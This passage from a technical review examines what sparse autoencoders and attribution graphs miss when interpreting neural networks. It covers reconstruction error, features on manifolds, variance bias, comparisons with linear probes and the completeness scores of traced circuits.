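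In the two middle layers that Engels and colleagues examined most closely, the nonlinear FVU stayed roughly constant as SAEs grew wider at a fixed L0. Almost all the improvement from extra latents came out of the linear part. When they extended the trend to very wide SAEs, the total error levelled off above the nonlinear error, so some linear error seemed likely to remain as well. This gives three parts:

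| Part of the error | As the SAE widens at fixed L0 | Likely content |
|---|---|---|
| Absent features | Shrinks | Features with no latent yet |
| Remaining linear error | Stays | Dense structure, active on most tokens |
| Nonlinear error | Stays roughly constant | Mistakes by the SAE, or structure it cannot express |

The division between the top two rows is less certain than the division between linear and nonlinear error, because it depends on extrapolating a curve. In other layers of the Gemma models, the nonlinear error fell somewhat with SAE width instead of staying constant, although there were too few SAEs to be sure. Allowing more latents to be active reduced the nonlinear error in every case tested.

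A single dominant direction could have distorted these figures, as it does in SAEs for some other models. To check, Delisle and Tan compared FVU with and without that direction in public SAE collections. The typical ratio was only 1.02 to 1.05 for Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, the two collections Engels and colleagues used, but 2.1 for Gemma Scope 2.

### Wider SAEs fail on the same tokens

Engels and colleagues also compared SAEs of different widths token by token. They could predict a larger SAE's squared error well by multiplying a smaller SAE's by a single constant, though the predictions got worse as the gap in width grew. The linear error also shrank with width on individual tokens, while the nonlinear error stayed mostly the same.

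If a mechanism operates mainly on text that one SAE reconstructs badly, other SAEs of the same type will probably reconstruct that text badly too, even if they are wider. A wider SAE therefore can't be relied on to find the features that a smaller one missed. Two SAEs can also agree about a mechanism while both missing the same part of it, so their agreement is weaker evidence of completeness than it appears.

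### What the linear error implies

Linear error is easier to reduce than nonlinear error, since a larger or better-targeted dictionary can capture some of it. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) tested better targeting by training SAEs for Gemma 2 9B on clinical text alone. These SAEs left a smaller error than the general-purpose Gemma Scope SAEs, and a larger fraction of it was nonlinear. The general-purpose SAEs had evidently missed linear structure that an SAE could learn from the right data, so for clinical mechanisms, at least, part of the gap reflects the SAE's training data.

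Whether a feature stays in the error also depends on how it co-occurs with features that already have latents. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) derives conditions that an ideal dictionary with an L1 penalty must satisfy. An existing latent could improve reconstruction by absorbing some of a feature that has no latent. But if that feature varies widely while the latent is off, absorbing it would make the latent active on many more tokens. The extra penalty can outweigh the better reconstruction, so the feature can remain in the error.

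Now suppose the missing feature is "labrador" and the existing latent represents "dog". Every labrador is a dog, so the latent is already active whenever the missing feature is. Dorrell shows that an optimal dictionary must then mix some of the labrador direction into the "dog" latent, even if the two directions are perpendicular. The error therefore underrepresents subtypes of concepts the SAE already has. Researchers who searched the error for missed features would find more of the independent ones, while the subtypes would be hidden inside latents with broader labels. Dorrell's conditions are necessary but not sufficient, and they describe ideal dictionaries rather than trained SAEs, which have imperfect encoders. A test of the related conditions on pairs of latents in a GPT-2 SAE found no violations on the kind of text the SAE was trained on, but found some on code and on French and German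 text.

The sparsity penalty also leaves weak features in the error, however wide the dictionary is. Dorrell gives a version of this limit for the whole reconstruction, in which adding a latent can't lower the loss once no token's error vector is longer than a threshold set by the penalty.

### What the nonlinear error might be

Nonlinear error has two possible sources. The SAE may have a latent for a feature but give it a slightly wrong direction or activity, which Engels and colleagues call introduced error. These mistakes are not a linear function of the activation because the encoder switches latents on and off at thresholds. If all nonlinear error were of this kind, it would distort known features without hiding any others. But the model may also contain structure that a sparse sum of directions cannot express, and the SAE would miss it.

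Engels and colleagues lean towards the view that the SAE itself introduces the nonlinear error. They trained new SAEs on each part of one SAE's error, choosing an SAE for which the two parts were about equal in size. The SAE trained on linear error left 54% of the variance unexplained, against 59% for the one trained on nonlinear error. Its latents also scored about five percentage points higher for interpretability when rated by a language model. The length of the nonlinear error was also harder to predict, which suggests that it contains fewer missing features. These differences all support the same view, but they are small. An SAE could still explain 41% of the variance in the nonlinear error, so the linear and nonlinear parts are far from a clean split between missing features and introduced error.

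They also tried to check the interpretation on artificial activations, where the answers were known. They used an SAE's reconstructions as the activations, removed some latents, and added noise either to the activations, to imitate dense structure, or to the SAE's output, to imitate introduced error. Their estimates of dense structure and introduced error correlated with the amounts of noise at 0.98 and 0.90. But when the activations were sums of random directions, the same method gave misleading results even without noise. It seems to work only when the artificial features are arranged like an SAE's latents, so the check assumes part of what it is supposed to establish.

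Engels and colleagues tested whether the encoder causes most of the nonlinear error. They kept the SAE's decoder but replaced its encoder with a slower search that fits each token's active latents to the activation step by step. Total FVU fell by 3–5%, but the nonlinear error hardly changed. The main remaining candidate causes are directions the SAE learned poorly and structure it cannot express.

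### Multi-dimensional features and manifolds

The best-understood structure of this second kind is a feature that needs more than one direction. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* defines a multi-dimensional feature as reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into two parts, $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{b}$, that are either statistically independent, so that $p(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{b}) = p(\mathbf{a})\,p(\mathbf{b})$, or never active together. For example, latitude and longitude might be independent parts of a location, and dog breeds might be parts that never occur together. A feature that cannot be split in either way is irreducible.

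For example, GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week in order around a circle, and the months in order around another. Intervention experiments on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B gave evidence that the models use these circles for calendar arithmetic, such as working out which day comes two days after Monday.

An SAE can reconstruct a circle, but it tends to learn many latents to do so, each pointing in a different direction and covering a short arc. Latents can't be negative and a point on the circle generally needs two coordinates, so a smaller set would often have two latents active at once, which the sparsity penalty discourages.

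It is possible to work out the error this leaves. Suppose a circle of radius 1 has $n$ evenly spaced latents, only one may be active, and every position is equally likely. A point at angle $\theta$ from the nearest latent has a squared error of $\sin^2\theta$, which averages

$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{n}{4\pi}\sin\frac{2\pi}{n}$$

This is 18% of the variance for 4 latents, 5% for 8 and 1.3% for 16. The best linear map predicts only the same fraction of the error, so with 8 latents about 95% of the error is nonlinear. The error from a circle covered this way would look almost exactly like the error that Engels and colleagues could not predict.

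But this error would also shrink about fourfold each time the number of latents on the shape doubled, whereas the nonlinear error in Gemma's middle layers barely changed as the SAEs got wider. Either wider SAEs put few of their new latents on such shapes, or the shapes account for little of the nonlinear error. Michaud and colleagues left open whether SAEs for real models use many of their latents on such shapes.

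A larger worry is that SAEs may reconstruct these shapes well without revealing them. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found manifolds for ages, temperatures, days and colours in Llama 3.1 8B. These manifolds are curved, low-dimensional shapes along which a concept varies continuously. When the researchers gradually moved an activation from the centre of the activations for one value to the centre for the next, the model's output changed smoothly, so the shapes affect behaviour.

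Bhalla and colleagues say that an SAE captures a manifold if the same small group of latents reconstructs every point on it. They built artificial activations from known manifolds in 128 dimensions and found that SAEs captured the manifolds best at an intermediate sparsity. When too few latents were active, the SAE broke each manifold into pieces. When too many were active, some were redundant and individual latents became less specific. SAEs for real models showed a mixture of these patterns, which Bhalla and colleagues call dilution.

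A diluted manifold may add nothing to the reconstruction error, but it is still missing from the list of mechanisms because someone inspecting latents one at a time sees a dozen detectors that look unrelated and no continuous variable. Bhalla and colleagues could recover some manifolds by looking for groups of latents whose activity was strongly correlated or anti-correlated, but this was unreliable because some latents served several purposes. The size of the reconstruction error therefore does not establish whether structure was missed.

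### Does the error matter to the model?

A reconstruction error could be large and have no effect on behaviour. The simplest way to test its effect is to insert the SAE's reconstruction into the model and compare the damage with that from a random change of the same size as the error. In an early experiment of this kind on GPT-2, reconstructions of the residual stream changed the next-token probabilities 2 to 4.5 times as much as random changes did, so SAEs seemed to be leaving out the directions that mattered most.

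The comparison with a random direction was unfair because activations vary much more along some directions than others. A purely random change falls mostly along directions where activations hardly vary and the model is less sensitive. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, instead used the difference between two other activations, either real ones or random ones with the same pattern of variation. Compared with this baseline, the reconstruction's average effect was no longer unusual. In layer 6 the two average effects were nearly the same, but the result varied considerably between layers.

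This correction removes the evidence that SAE errors are especially harmful. But the difference between two activations is a mixture of features, so the new result implies that the errors still do about as much damage as ordinary features would. Lee and Heimersheim also relied on averages, which could hide a few tokens where the error matters a great deal.

The linear and nonlinear parts of the SAE's error both increase the model's loss. When Engels and colleagues added either part back to the reconstruction, the loss recovered roughly in proportion to that part's size. Nonlinear error therefore can't be dismissed as noise, even if the SAE creates it.

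Removing the unreconstructed part can even improve a model's predictions. *ScopeSAE* (2026) describes an SAE whose reconstruction gave the model a lower loss than the true activation did. Adding back the part of the error unrelated to the current prediction raised the loss by 0.33. The lower loss is not evidence that the SAE captured the original model's mechanisms, because a model that predicts better with an SAE inserted is no longer computing what the original computed.

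Average loss is also weak evidence about any specific behaviour. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, traced how Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B produce a verb that agrees with its subject. After "The athlete that the managers like", for example, the next verb should be "does", not "do", even though the nearest noun is plural. They treated each latent, and the error at each point in the network, as a possible part of the circuit. They then set everything outside the circuit to its average value and measured how much of the model's preference for the right verb remained.

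With the errors included, about 500 parts accounted for most of the preference in Gemma. When Marks and colleagues removed the residual stream's errors, performance fell severely and adding more latents could not restore it, so the latents alone were not enough to explain how Gemma follows a basic rule of English grammar. Removing the errors of the MLPs and attention layers reduced performance less.

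In a follow-up experiment on Gemma, setting the residual-stream errors at the last word to their averages in all but the last two layers left only 13% of the normal preference. Restoring the 25 most important latents in each of layers 18 and 19 brought it back to roughly 75–85%. Much of the errors' influence apparently passed through these few latents, one of which represented a plural subject.

The errors may therefore have held intermediate steps that no earlier latent represented. Averaging them may also have given later layers unfamiliar inputs, which stopped those layers from computing the latents properly. But errors taken from a sentence with the opposite kind of subject pushed the model towards the other verb, so they carried some information about the subject. Agreement is among the most common patterns in English text, so if SAEs missed a step in it, the frequency threshold can't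 be the reason. However, the test covered one behaviour in one model, and no one seems to have repeated it separately for linear and nonlinear error.

### What an error level says about missed mechanisms

Even among SAEs for the same place in the same model, lower reconstruction error doesn't reliably mean a better account of behaviour. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) compares six SAEs at one point in Gemma 3 1B on copying, subject-verb agreement and identifying the indirect object of a sentence. It tests how well the effects of changing latents separately predict the effect of changing several together. Across 1,800 measurements per behaviour, the correlation between FVU and errors in the sign of the combined effect was between −0.11 and −0.01, so predictions were, if anything, very slightly worse where reconstruction was better. A measure of how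 poorly the separate effects added up was much more strongly correlated with these errors, at 0.27 to 0.43.

An error level limits how many missing features of ordinary strength can be active at once. Suppose 60 features are active on an average token, all equally strong and in perpendicular directions, and missing features account for 5% of the variance. Then about 3 missing features are active on an average token. The total number of missing features depends on how rare they are. There are 3,000 if each is active on one token in a thousand, and 30 million if each is active on one in ten million.

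The average also doesn't show where the missing features are. An average error of 5% could mean 5% on every token, or 50% on a tenth of the tokens and nothing on the rest. Engels and colleagues found that SAEs of different widths reconstruct the same tokens poorly, which is closer to the second pattern. To judge whether an SAE could have missed a mechanism for a particular behaviour, researchers need to measure its error on the tokens where that behaviour occurs and test what happens to the behaviour when they remove that error.

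## Are the features that are easy to detect the ones that matter?

The SAE loss favours features that account for a lot of variance. If those features also have the largest effects on behaviour, the ones that SAEs miss hardly matter.

There is some reason to expect easily detected features to be the ones that matter, because a network with limited room should use it for the features it needs most. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes a small network that had to compress 32 features into 8 dimensions and then rebuild them. Its loss gave each feature 90% as much weight as the one before. The network dropped the 10 features with the least weight and represented the other 22 well, although the last of these had only about a ninth of the weight of the first. The network therefore represented only the most important features. But an SAE can't miss a feature that the network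 has dropped, so whether the easily detected features are the ones that matter depends on how strongly a network represents the features it keeps.

Among those features, strength and importance can come apart, because later weights can make up for a weak signal. Suppose an activation is

$$\mathbf{x} = 10\,a\,\mathbf{f}_1 + b\,\mathbf{f}_2$$

where $a$ and $b$ are independent, each is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the two directions are perpendicular and have length one. One output multiplies the activation along $\mathbf{f}_1$ by 0.1 and gets $a$ exactly. Another multiplies the activation along $\mathbf{f}_2$ by 1 and gets $b$ exactly. The network computes both equally well, but $a$ accounts for 100 of the 101 units of variance.

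### An easy feature and a hard one

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, tested whether training produces gaps like this. They trained a small four-layer network on lists of 32 zeros and ones. One output had to copy a single input, which is easy to compute. Another had to give the parity of four other inputs, which is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. Parity is hard because knowing any three of the four reveals nothing about the answer. The remaining inputs were irrelevant.

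The trained networks got both outputs right on every example in a held-out test set. The two features were statistically independent and each determined one output, so by design neither was more important than the other. Lampinen and colleagues measured how much of the variance in the last hidden layer each feature explained. *Representation biases*, a follow-up by the same group, reports over 50% for the easy feature and around 5% for parity. The easy feature's share kept growing long after the network had mastered it, especially while the network was improving fastest at parity.

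To check that the network used both representations, Lampinen and colleagues took the difference between the typical activations for inputs with and without a feature, then added multiples of it to the network's activations or subtracted them. Changing the activations along the easy feature's direction flipped the easy output on every test example and left the parity output unchanged. Changing them along the parity direction did the reverse, unless the change was extremely large. Flipping the parity output also took a smaller change, as the arithmetic above would suggest, so the output was more sensitive to the weaker representation.

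They also tried simplifying the network with principal component analysis, which keeps the few perpendicular directions with the most variance and, like an SAE, aims for a small squared reconstruction error. With two components, the network still got the easy feature perfectly right, but it stayed at chance on parity until they kept at least four. Dropping the top components instead had the opposite effect, and parity survived better. When they trained networks on more easy features, parity moved into later and later components.

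### Why parity takes up so little variance

Easy features account for more of the variance partly because networks learn them sooner. When Lampinen and colleagues trained a network on parity first and added the easy feature later, the gap narrowed, but the easy feature still accounted for more of the variance than parity did.

The rest comes from the number of ways to compute a nonlinear feature. For example, a network can compute the parity of two inputs, X and Y, as "X or Y, but not both" or as "X without Y, or Y without X". These methods use different intermediate results, and a network may use several at once. Its activity then varies with the intermediate results as well as the final answer, so parity alone accounts for little of the variance.

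Lampinen and colleagues tested this by counting the variance that any of the 16 possible patterns of the four inputs could explain, which covers every intermediate result that depends only on those inputs. This alone did not close the gap, but the gap vanished when they also trained the network on parity first. In some cases, the hard feature then explained slightly more variance than the easy one.

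Some of the original gap therefore depends on what counts as the hard feature. An SAE might capture the intermediate results reasonably well and give each its own latent. Someone reading the latents' labels would then find detectors for particular combinations of inputs, and might never learn that the network computes parity.

### How general is the bias?

Frequency has a similar effect to difficulty. In networks that computed two easy and two hard features perfectly, features present in 10% of examples took up less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%. Rarity alone explains some of this difference, since the rarer feature has only 36% as much variance at equal strength. Still, an SAE that favours common features would add to a bias already present in the representations.

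The results for other networks are more mixed. In transformers, the type of network behind language models, features usually took up more variance just before the output if they were simpler, had more possible values, or had to be reported earlier by the model. For example, a noun's identity took up more variance than whether it was singular or plural. But in transformers that read nested brackets, the depth of nesting dominated simpler features in the part of the network that processes the input.

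Image networks were the clearest exception. Lampinen and colleagues trained two kinds to report the colour, texture and shape of an object. Ordinary convolutional networks represented colour most strongly, as expected, since a single pixel can reveal it. Residual networks (ResNets), whose layers add to a running total much as a language model's do, represented shape much more strongly than colour or texture, although they learned it most slowly. When the image contained three objects and each question had only two possible answers, both kinds represented colour and texture more strongly than shape, and the biases had almost disappeared by the second-to-last layer. Some training settings also reversed the bias in the small networks that computed parity.

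The experiments therefore support the claim that a feature's share of the variance can be a poor guide to its importance, even in a network that has learned its task perfectly. They don't support a rule that hard features are always weak, and they can't show how often variance is a poor guide in a language model. Lampinen and colleagues deliberately made the features equally important, whereas a language model's features surely differ enormously in importance, and the important ones could still tend to be strong.

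### Does the bias carry over to SAEs?

Lampinen and colleagues inferred a bias in SAEs from the squared-error term in the loss, but did not train an SAE to check. The result for principal components does not necessarily hold for SAEs. Keeping only two components discards everything else, while an SAE can have more latents than the layer has dimensions. If the SAE has enough latents and parity is strong enough to overcome the sparsity penalty, it could represent both features.

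A direct test would be to train SAEs on networks like these and compare how often they recover the easy and hard features, but no one seems to have published one. The closest result is a theorem in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) about a behaviour, such as reasoning, with two components. One is a stable cue, like the word "wait", that lies along a single direction. The other varies over many directions, because the same reasoning can take many forms. The theorem shows that an L1 penalty suppresses the second component exponentially as its number of dimensions grows, while the cue is comparatively easy to retain.

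This happens because the penalty applies to each direction separately. Suppose the cue has strength 2, and the other component has the same typical total strength but spreads it evenly over $d$ perpendicular directions, with a normal distribution in each. With $\lambda = 1$, the threshold of $\lambda/2$ derived earlier is 0.5, so the cue exceeds it. The other component's strength in a given direction exceeds it 62% of the time if $d = 4$, about 1% of the time if $d = 100$, and less than once in a million if $d = 400$. When $d$ is large, someone looking for reasoning latents would therefore find one for the word "wait" but would probably miss the other component.

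The theorem describes an ideal sparse decoder rather than a trained SAE, and it drastically simplifies reasoning by treating it as random variation within a subspace. But it identifies a bias that more latents would not fix, because the dictionary in this example already contains every necessary direction.

There is also some evidence from real models that prioritizing variance makes SAEs worse at preserving the model's behavior. When Delisle and Tan's SAE did not have to reconstruct the one direction that dominated the variance, inserting it damaged the model up to 44% less with the same number of active latents. This suggests that reconstructing that direction had used up latents that could have represented information the model needed for its predictions.

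### Simple features in an image classifier

The best evidence that the easy features are the important ones comes from Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*. They extracted 10,000 features from the second-to-last layer of a ResNet trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They called a feature simple if a linear probe could read it from early layers, and complex if a probe could read it only from layers near the end. Simple features included sky, grass and watermarks, while the most complex included whiskers and insect legs.

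In that layer, a feature's effect on the score for a class is just its activity $z$ multiplied by a fixed weight $w$. Fel and colleagues defined its importance as the average size of this product:

$$\Gamma = \mathbb{E}\,|w\,z|$$

After one pass through the training data, a feature's importance had no clear relation to its complexity. By the end of training, complex features were generally less important. The network's most important features had also become simpler, so they could be read at earlier layers.

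Lampinen and colleagues found a possible reason why features that are easy to detect might also matter more. They trained new classifiers on their networks' representations, using labels that the easy and hard features predicted equally well. When both features were highly predictive, the classifiers relied more on the easy one. The later layers of a deep network may also rely more on strong features, in which case a feature's strength would help make it important.

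If this held for language models, an SAE's bias toward strong features would be fairly harmless. But the ImageNet result follows partly from how the study measured importance. If a feature is active with strength $a$ on a fraction $p$ of images, its importance is $|w|\,a\,p$ and its variance is $a^2p(1-p)$. Importance increases with both strength and frequency, and so does variance as long as the feature is present in fewer than half the images. By this measure, a feature that adds 10 points to a class score on one image in a thousand is as important as one that adds 0.01 to every image. Fel and colleagues note that frequent features score higher. An average is a reasonable guide to ordinary performance, but a poor guide to the mechanism for a rare behaviour, which may be the one a safety researcher cares about.

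The features also came from a dictionary trained to minimise reconstruction error, so the study compares only features that such a tool had already found. But whatever the dictionary missed rarely changed the network's answer on typical images. The classifier made the same prediction from the reconstruction as from the true activation more than 99% of the time.

Complex features, which Fel and colleagues call "support features", also mattered little individually but were significant as a group. When the researchers removed them progressively, starting with the most complex, the classifier's performance fell noticeably. A tool could therefore miss a large part of a network's ability by missing many features that each seem negligible.

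### Can SAEs detect concepts that people choose in advance?

Another way to test whether SAEs find what matters is to start with a concept someone wants to detect and check whether the latents capture it. The usual baseline is a linear probe trained on the model's full activations. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline appeared on a front page. They used Gemma 2 9B and repeated the main experiments on Llama 3.1 8B.

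For each task, they picked the 16 or 128 latents whose average activity differed most between the two classes and trained a classifier on them. They compared this with five standard classifiers trained directly on the activations. They scored each classifier by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. To avoid choosing methods after seeing their final scores, they used validation data to select the best method for each task, then measured whether adding the SAE classifiers to the options improved the final score.

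With plenty of data, SAE classifiers scored best in validation on 14 of the 113 tasks, but including them as an option slightly lowered average performance. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected SAE latents to help more when data was scarce, one class was rare, some labels were wrong, or the test examples differed from the training examples. They found no consistent advantage in any of these conditions.

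SAE classifiers beat the alternatives on only 2.2% of datasets when both used just the last token. This rose to 19.6% when the SAE classifiers could use each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text, but fell to 8.7% when the alternatives could also use the whole text. According to Lamsiyah and colleagues, such differences in baselines are one reason studies disagree about whether SAEs are useful.

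In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar result for a more obviously important task, detecting whether a user's request to Gemma 2 9B has harmful intent. They trained on about 4,000 prompts, some containing jailbreaks, which are phrasings designed to get a model to comply with harmful requests. They tested on 3,850 prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks that had not appeared in training. They also included harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request to put a dangerous question into capital letters.

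A linear probe scored at least 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. No single SAE latent could fit even the training set. About 20 together could, and they also did well on new prompts of the same kind, but distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

### Do these failures show missing features?

An SAE can fail such a test even when it has found a feature for the concept. In one of Kantamneni and colleagues' tasks, the classifier had to detect the phrase "living room". A latent labelled as responding to mentions of living rooms scored 0.99 on English text but 0.64 on the same text translated into French. It did not activate on the French phrase at all. The feature was narrower than its label suggested, a fault related to splitting and absorption.

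Kantamneni and colleagues compared SAEs with about 16,000 to 1 million latents and found that size made relatively little difference, but SAEs that allowed more latents to be active at once did better. This also suggests that the problem is not simply a lack of latents for rare concepts, because larger SAEs should then have helped. The pattern is consistent with sparsity removing information. Engels and colleagues likewise found that allowing more active latents reduced the nonlinear error.

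In the most informative check, Smith and colleagues trained one linear probe on the SAE's full reconstruction, so that the probe could use every latent at once, and another on the true activation. The reconstruction probe scored 0.0018 lower on familiar prompts and 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones, or 0.039 lower with an SAE trained further on chat data. If these are differences in AUC, like the team's main results, then on unfamiliar prompts the probe on the true activation ranked at most one pair of prompts in a thousand the wrong way round, and the reconstruction probe about one in twenty.

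The reconstruction had therefore lost information that helped to identify harmful intent in new settings, and this loss barely showed in the results on familiar prompts. A missing SAE feature could explain the loss, but so could many feature directions that are each slightly wrong, or a probe that learned to use different cues when trained on the reconstructed activations.

Smith and colleagues consider four explanations for the wider failure and suspect a mixture of them. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts. The SAE may have learned the relevant concepts imperfectly, may lack some of them, or may represent misleading clues just as well as real ones.

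Sam Marks, first author of *Sparse Feature Circuits*, objected in a comment on the DeepMind team's post that the experiment could not show whether the SAE was complete. He argued that even an SAE that broke activations into understandable latents with nothing missing might not generalise better than an ordinary probe. In his view, the experiment instead tests whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts. A member of the team replied that a small shortfall would have been acceptable, but such a large gap implied that the SAEs had not found the right concepts.

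Another commenter pointed out that the model might have its own concept of harmful intent, slightly different from the dataset's. An SAE that captured the model's concept perfectly would then score worse than a probe trained on the dataset's labels. The commenter suggested predicting the model's own behaviour instead, such as whether it will refuse. That would be a better test for this question, because the model may not use a concept that people find important.

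Marks's objection is convincing for the classifiers that use few latents, so most of these comparisons are weak evidence about missing features. It is less convincing for the probe on the full reconstruction, which was not limited to a few latents. The probe result and the "English direction" that hand-checked latents could not reproduce show that SAEs can lose information that matters for a task or a behaviour. Neither result shows how common such losses are.

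### Are SAEs better at discovering unknown concepts?

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, defend SAEs by arguing that the negative results come from tasks where the researcher specifies a concept beforehand, then tries to detect it or steer the model towards it. SAEs start at a disadvantage on these tasks because a reconstruction can't contain more information than the original activation. They attribute the positive results to tasks where the researcher is trying to discover unknown concepts and can search the long list of candidates that an SAE supplies.

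One of their examples is a study of what makes people click on news headlines. Its SAE-based method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than methods without an SAE, and human raters found them more helpful. Another is Anthropic's work on how Claude writes rhyming couplets. When the first line ended in "grab it", latents for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it" were active before the model began the second line. This suggested that the model was planning the rhyme, which few people would have thought to train a probe for.

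The probing studies offer some support. Kantamneni and colleagues noticed many wrong labels in a well-known grammar dataset after examining a single latent that responded to ungrammatical text. On the mislabelled examples, this latent was much more accurate than a classifier trained on the dataset. Smith and colleagues found a latent for question marks that revealed a flaw in their own data, where only the harmless prompts contained questions. But Kantamneni and colleagues also showed that an ordinary classifier could expose such flaws if they looked at the texts that activated it most. SAEs may therefore be convenient for discovery but not necessary.

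Peng and colleagues add that discovery can work with unreliable latents, because researchers can check a candidate concept by labeling the headlines directly and seeing whether it predicts clicks. This check deals well with false concepts that SAEs suggest, but it does not reveal the concepts they fail to suggest. Someone searching for unknown concepts has nothing to compare the list with, while someone who already wants to detect harmful intent can train a probe, compare it with the SAE and notice the shortfall. A skewed list therefore does the most damage in discovery, the use that Peng and colleagues recommend.

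Causal experiments only partly solve this problem. They can confirm that a latent on the list affects behaviour, but *Representation biases* points out that researchers usually choose what to intervene on with the same tools that favour strong signals. A strong intervention on one feature can also hide the contribution of others, so that one of several mechanisms looks like the only one.

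## Which circuits get traced, and how much does the tool decide?

Missing one part of a mechanism can do more harm than missing one feature in an SAE's list, because researchers trace mechanisms backwards from the output and have to stop at any part they can't identify.

The best-known mechanisms traced this way come from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025), which applied attribution graphs to Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one case, the model completed "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph had latents for Texas between those for Dallas and Austin, as well as a more direct route from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas latents and activated California ones, the model answered "Sacramento", so it was using Texas as an intermediate step.

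Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published examples from among these successes. They say they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved even in those cases. They call the published cases "undoubtedly a biased sample" shaped by the limits of their tools.

### Which prompts fail

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* lists six situations in which the method gives little insight:

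| Situation | Why the graph doesn't help |
|---|---|
| The model reasons over several sentences | Each graph covers one output token, and there may be no single decisive token |
| The prompt is longer than about 100 tokens | The software can't handle it, and the graph would be more complicated |
| The model takes many internal steps | Tracing loses information at each step |
| The prompt has obscure names or disguised wording | The transcoder lacks the right latents, so error nodes dominate |
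| The question is why the model did *not* do something | The graph leaves out inactive latents |
| The output repeats an earlier word | The graph only links the word to its repetition |

Tracing therefore tends to succeed on short prompts about familiar subjects, where a few steps lead to one decisive word. Given the frequency threshold for SAE latents, we would expect the problem with obscure names. The other five problems would remain even if the transcoder had a latent for every concept.

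A success rate of 25% could produce either a representative sample or a skewed one. Suppose half of all prompts depend mainly on how the model directs its attention. If the method succeeds on 25% of these and 25% of the rest, the successes are representative in this respect. If it succeeds on 5% and 45%, the overall rate is still 25%, but only a tenth of the successes depend mainly on attention. The list of failures suggests the second case is closer to the truth, though Lindsey and colleagues don't give a separate rate for each kind of prompt. They also chose which prompts to try, so the success rate on ordinary text could be quite different.

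A failure to find a mechanism can also be ambiguous. When Claude wrote rhyming couplets, Lindsey and colleagues found latents for the planned rhyme in about half of the poems they investigated. The model may plan only some of its rhymes, or it may plan more of them using features that the transcoder has no latents for. The graphs can't distinguish between these explanations, so "about half" estimates how often researchers can detect planning, which may be less often than the model plans.

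### Completeness, replacement and pruning

Ameisen and colleagues compute two scores for each graph. Both use the absolute sizes of the edges into each node, rescaled to add up to 1. One of them, the completeness score, is the share of a node's input that comes from latents and tokens instead of error nodes, averaged over the graph's nodes, with more weight on nodes that influence the output more.

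The replacement score applies to whole paths. Random walks start at the output and move backwards, following each edge with a probability proportional to its size, until they reach a prompt token or an error node. The score is the share of walks that end at a token.

One example graph, built from a cross-layer transcoder with 10 million latents, had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. With single-layer transcoders on the same prompt, completeness was almost as high (0.78), but replacement was only 0.37.

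Path length probably explains most of this difference. If error nodes supply a fifth of the input at every step, a walk of $n$ steps reaches a token with probability

$$0.8^n$$

which is 51% for three steps, 33% for five and 11% for ten. Ameisen and colleagues report an average path length of 2.3 steps for the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 for the single-layer ones. Using these lengths with the two completeness scores gives replacement scores of about 0.60 and 0.40, close to the actual ones. The same level of error therefore does much more damage to the account of a long mechanism than to that of a short one.

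Cross-layer transcoders shorten paths partly by merging steps that the model may take separately. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the single-layer graph contained a path of seven consecutive Copenhagen latents, which the cross-layer graph collapsed into latents in the first layer. The single-layer graph also showed Copenhagen and Denmark latents reinforcing one another from layer to layer, which the cross-layer graph didn't show. Ameisen and colleagues note that if the model itself works the way the single-layer graph shows, the clearer cross-layer graph is less faithful.

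Pruning then removes the nodes with the least influence on the output. Ameisen and colleagues count everything they remove as error, so pruning lowers completeness. For a prompt that asked the model to finish an acronym, they report:

| Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (default setting) | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

Expanding the graph from 55 nodes to 236 adds 0.17 to its completeness. Most researchers would probably accept the smaller graph, since even 55 nodes take time to interpret. But pruning tends to remove mechanisms that consist of many small contributions, because each contribution looks dispensable on its own.

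The diagrams in the published case studies are even simpler, because researchers group similar latents by hand and leave out the uninteresting parts. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately don't score these diagrams, so the scores of 0.80 and 0.61 apply to an unpruned graph, not to the diagrams most readers see.

The scores also depend on adding the reconstruction errors back. In a harder test, Ameisen and colleagues replaced the small 18-layer model's MLPs with the transcoder and made no corrections. The modified model chose the same next token as the original in 50% of cases. The test used only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, which excluded the easiest ones.

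A high score doesn't guarantee that the model uses the mechanism in the graph. To test this, Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes in the original model and in the version the graph describes, which has errors added back and attention fixed. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the normalised squared error was already about 0.4. The differences grew considerably over later layers, which makes long mechanisms harder to verify as well as to trace.

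### What the graphs leave out

Neither score counts attention patterns as missing, because the graphs treat them as given. An attention head selects which earlier tokens to read from and copies some information from them to the current token. The graphs include the copying but not the selection.

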